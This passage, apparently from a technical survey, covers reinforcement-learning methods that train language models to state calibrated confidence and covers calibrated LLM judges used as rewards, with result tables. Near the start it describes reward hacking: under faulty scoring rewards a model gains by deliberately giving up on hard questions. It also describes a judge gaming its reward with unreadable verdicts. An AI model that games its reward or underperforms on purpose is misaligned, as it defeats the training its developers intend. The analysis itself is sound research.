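| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
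| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two faulty rewards did the most damage, in relative terms, on hard questions, where the model had the most to gain by giving up. On one set of maths problems, both reduced accuracy to about zero. On another, accuracy fell by less than six points with log loss and hardly at all with the doubled squared error, so a developer who tested on only one dataset could miss the fault. Reducing the weight on log loss to about 0.19 prevented the collapse. At that weight, the model gains by giving up only when its answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

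### Accuracy and calibration after training

The main RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO. One model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Two-thirds of these were missing one or both key paragraphs, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Another model trained on 15,000 maths problems. Each cell in the table gives the result for correctness-only training first, then the result for RLCR. Confidence is the number the model stated.

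| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

On the kind of question used in training, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also improved the ranking of answers, which recalibration can't do. On new kinds of questions, correctness-only training made the model's calibration worse, while RLCR improved it. Errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that RLCR gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee good calibration.

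Correctness-only training destroyed less than the AUROC of 0.50 suggests. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's token probabilities were badly inflated but had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On maths they were close to chance (0.52). A separate 7B model, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, reached 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on maths. So a developer who can run a second model may get a better ranking on familiar questions without changing the reward, though RLCR's ranking was better on new ones.

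Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Two results are less encouraging. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. On CommonsenseQA, where every method answered about 90% of questions correctly, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it always claimed 85% to 100% confidence. J1-style judges looked good on RewardBench for the same reason.

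### The case for a conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that accuracy and calibration pull a model in opposite directions during training.

Training that rewards only correctness concentrates probability because the expected reward on a question is the total probability of all the right responses. Putting all the probability on one right response gives the same expected reward as spreading it over several, so nothing in the reward keeps the distribution spread out. The resulting certainty is justified on the training questions, but the model carries it over to similar questions that it gets wrong. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence on the AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, although it solved only about 40% of them.

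Their second argument concerns gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's weights. Suppose the model is overconfident on average, but more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Raising accuracy means making the right responses more likely. This also raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that the two gradients then point in opposing directions:

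$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{accuracy}}, \nabla J_{\text{calibration}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(\text{correctness}, \text{confidence}) < 0$$

Here $\ell$ is the calibration loss and $c$ is average confidence.

The proof is weaker than it looks because it includes the change in confidence but not in accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with 95% confidence, and half are wrong, with 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training moves ten points of probability from wrong responses to right ones, average confidence rises to 91% but accuracy rises to 60%, so the gap shrinks to 31 points. In general, such a shift raises accuracy by the full amount moved, and average confidence by that amount times the difference in confidence between right and wrong responses. Since this difference can't exceed 1, the gap can't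 widen.

A conflict could still arise because GRPO gives each response a single combined score, which applies to the reasoning, the answer and the confidence alike. With RLCR, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong answer given with the same confidence $q$. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, a model that reports 10% confidence gains only 0.20 by being right, compared with 1 under a correctness-only reward, so it has a weaker signal to learn from. (Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would restore part of the signal.) If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, a correctness-only reward provides no signal, but RLCR gives the highest reward to the least confident response and so reinforces its faulty reasoning as well as its low confidence.

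All of this is consistent with the derivation of $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which shows which behaviour earns the most reward, because training takes a limited number of noisy steps and may stop well short of it.

### Separating the two rewards

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards a response's reasoning and answer tokens separately from its confidence tokens. The update to the reasoning and answer tokens depends on whether the answer is correct. The reward for the confidence tokens is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight sampled answers that were right. If two of the eight were right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the others.

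They compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, averaging over five sets of competition maths problems.

| Training | Confidence read from | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | Stated number | 57.3% | 0.258 |

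The last two rows are the best evidence that combining the rewards does harm, since separating them improved both accuracy and calibration. The comparison with RLCR is less clear. The correctness-only model also lost three points when it had to state a confidence, apparently because the prompt changed, leaving it less than one point ahead of RLCR.

RLCR fell furthest behind on the hardest problems, as expected from the weaker signal. It was 0.2 points below the higher of the two correctness-only figures on MATH-500 and 9.7 points below it on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gap is about three problems.

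DCPO is also flawed, because its confidence reward uses absolute error, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is not a proper scoring rule. In the example with two right answers out of eight, a model that couldn't tell which of its answers were right would earn the most reward by always stating 12.5% confidence instead of the accurate 25%. The measured calibration was still good, perhaps because the model could usually tell to some extent which answers were right.

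Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, independently reran RLCR and also found that it lowered maths accuracy compared with correctness-only training. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On other subjects, RLCR lowered accuracy for Qwen2.5 but raised it for Llama and Qwen3-8B. Lee and Lee's method has the model give a second confidence score, for its reasoning. It penalises a mismatch between the two scores when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of Qwen's lost accuracy and more than half of Llama's, with a lower ECE than RLCR for both.

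Their extra penalties also change which confidence is best to state. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best by stating 40%. Some caution may be useful in a judge, but its stated confidence would no longer be exactly calibrated.

Other researchers have proposed similar remedies. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also gives the answer and the confidence separate credit, after finding that ordinary GRPO can do much worse with a logarithmic confidence reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues for replacing the stated number with a readout that training can adjust directly, without sampling different numbers and comparing their rewards.

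### What changes for a judge

Judges that compare two responses should have less trouble than models that solve maths problems. If a judge picks the response it thinks is better, its honest confidence is at least 50%. The reward is then at least 1 higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one given with the same confidence, so the signal is at least as strong as under a correctness-only reward.

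Such a judge also can't easily give up by choosing a verdict it is sure is wrong. To be sure, it would have to know the right verdict, and giving that one earns a higher reward. This holds even with log loss, as long as the judge has to name A or B. If it can instead produce an unreadable verdict that counts as wrong, it can be sure of being wrong without knowing the right answer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* closed a loophole of this kind by giving its judge −8 for unreadable verdicts, while no readable verdict could score below −6.

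This reasoning fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose judges became both more accurate and better calibrated when trained with a squared-error reward. However, those judges stated a probability for one response instead of choosing a verdict and then rating their confidence in it. The direct test would be to train J1 or a similar judge with and without RLCR's extra term, but no one seems to have done this.

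A judge that writes no reasoning may not need reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that when the right labels are known, a developer can train the model's probabilities directly on a proper scoring rule. This has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with that rule as the reward, but avoids sampling noise.

### A calibrated judge as the reward

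*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, by Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI, examines whether a judge's calibration helps the models it trains. The judge, which FuturixAI built, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B with an added output layer. It is a typed decision model, meaning that it answers questions with a fixed list of options (typed questions).

The reward takes three steps to compute:

1. The judge sees a maths problem and a model's solution, and answers whether the final answer is correct or incorrect. It never sees the reference answer.
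2. It answers again with the two options in the opposite order, and the method averages the two probabilities of "correct". This reduces position bias, as in SCOPE.
3. Platt scaling, with a slope of 1.036 and an intercept of −0.556, turns the average into the reward. An average of 50%, for example, becomes 36%.

The researchers fitted the two Platt parameters on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models, then froze the parameters. In separate tests on fixed datasets, about 100 labels gave most of the benefit.

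They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 5,584 maths problems for 100 steps. They repeated the run with four other settings for comparison. One used the original Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, with the same prompt, averaging and Platt scaling, but read its confidence from the token probabilities of the options.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
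| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

On MATH500, training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key. The random reward produced almost no gain, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But the judge was about 15 times the size of the model it trained, and the result may not hold when a judge grades a model as capable as itself.

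### Did the calibration help?

Agnihotri and Kapoor checked each judge's calibration on the 25,600 solutions that the model wrote while training with that judge. The calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the token-probability judge. The calibrated judge showed no sign of increasingly overrating the model's work as training went on.

Both judges were underconfident throughout training. The calibrated judge's average probability was 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy, and the other judge's was 9 to 13 points below. Fresh labels from the model being trained could probably have corrected much of either gap. The two judges differed less in how well they ranked solutions, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.943.

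On MATH500, the model trained with the calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the token-probability judge. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +3.1 points, and the researchers trained only one model with each judge. When they evaluated one unchanged model twice, its two scores differed by about a point. They make no claim about which judge trains a better model, and the study doesn't establish that better calibration of the reward leads to better training.

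GRPO may explain why the difference was so small. It subtracts the average reward for each problem, so a judge that scores every solution to a problem 10 points too low produces the same update as a calibrated one. The update depends on how the judge separates the solutions to that problem, and in 57% of cases the model's eight solutions were all right or all wrong. When only one was right, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the token-probability judge 52%. Calibration should matter more when rewards have to be comparable across problems, or when a system uses the same probabilities to decide which verdicts people should check.

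The original model's hidden states held some of the missing information. On a set of single responses, training a new output layer on those hidden states improved the token-probability judge's Brier score from 0.217 to 0.198, much as a probe would. The same procedure on the company's judge gave 0.177, so that judge's training seems to have changed what the hidden states contain and not just how the output layer uses them.

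### When the problems get harder

The researchers also trained a model only on the 1,758 problems it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. On these problems, the judge gave the model's solutions an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. On the full set, the same judge with the same two Platt parameters had been slightly underconfident.

It still ranked these solutions well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so most of the problem was inflation, probably because the Platt parameters were fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them on about 100 labelled hard solutions, but they didn't test this. After 50 training steps on the hard problems, with a reward that also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error, the model scored 74.1% on MATH500. When trained with the answer key, it scored 75.3%, a difference that could be chance.

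The correction fitted on maths transferred better to other subjects. It lowered the calibrated judge's ECE on general knowledge, instruction following, graduate science and code. It raised the token-probability judge's ECE on all four, which matches the harm Afrin and Shihab found from borrowed corrections. Even the calibrated judge was overconfident on code. Only 74% of the programs were right when its uncorrected probability exceeded 90%. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled programs reduced its ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

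A judge's answers to typed questions can depend on what the options are called, even if it gives the same probability in both option orders. Averaging over orders doesn't address this weakness. Antunes and colleagues cite a test of JEV, the commercial decision model, in which swapping the words "yes" and "no" between two written criteria changed about half of its answers. A developer would therefore need to vary the labels too before trusting a judge's confidence.
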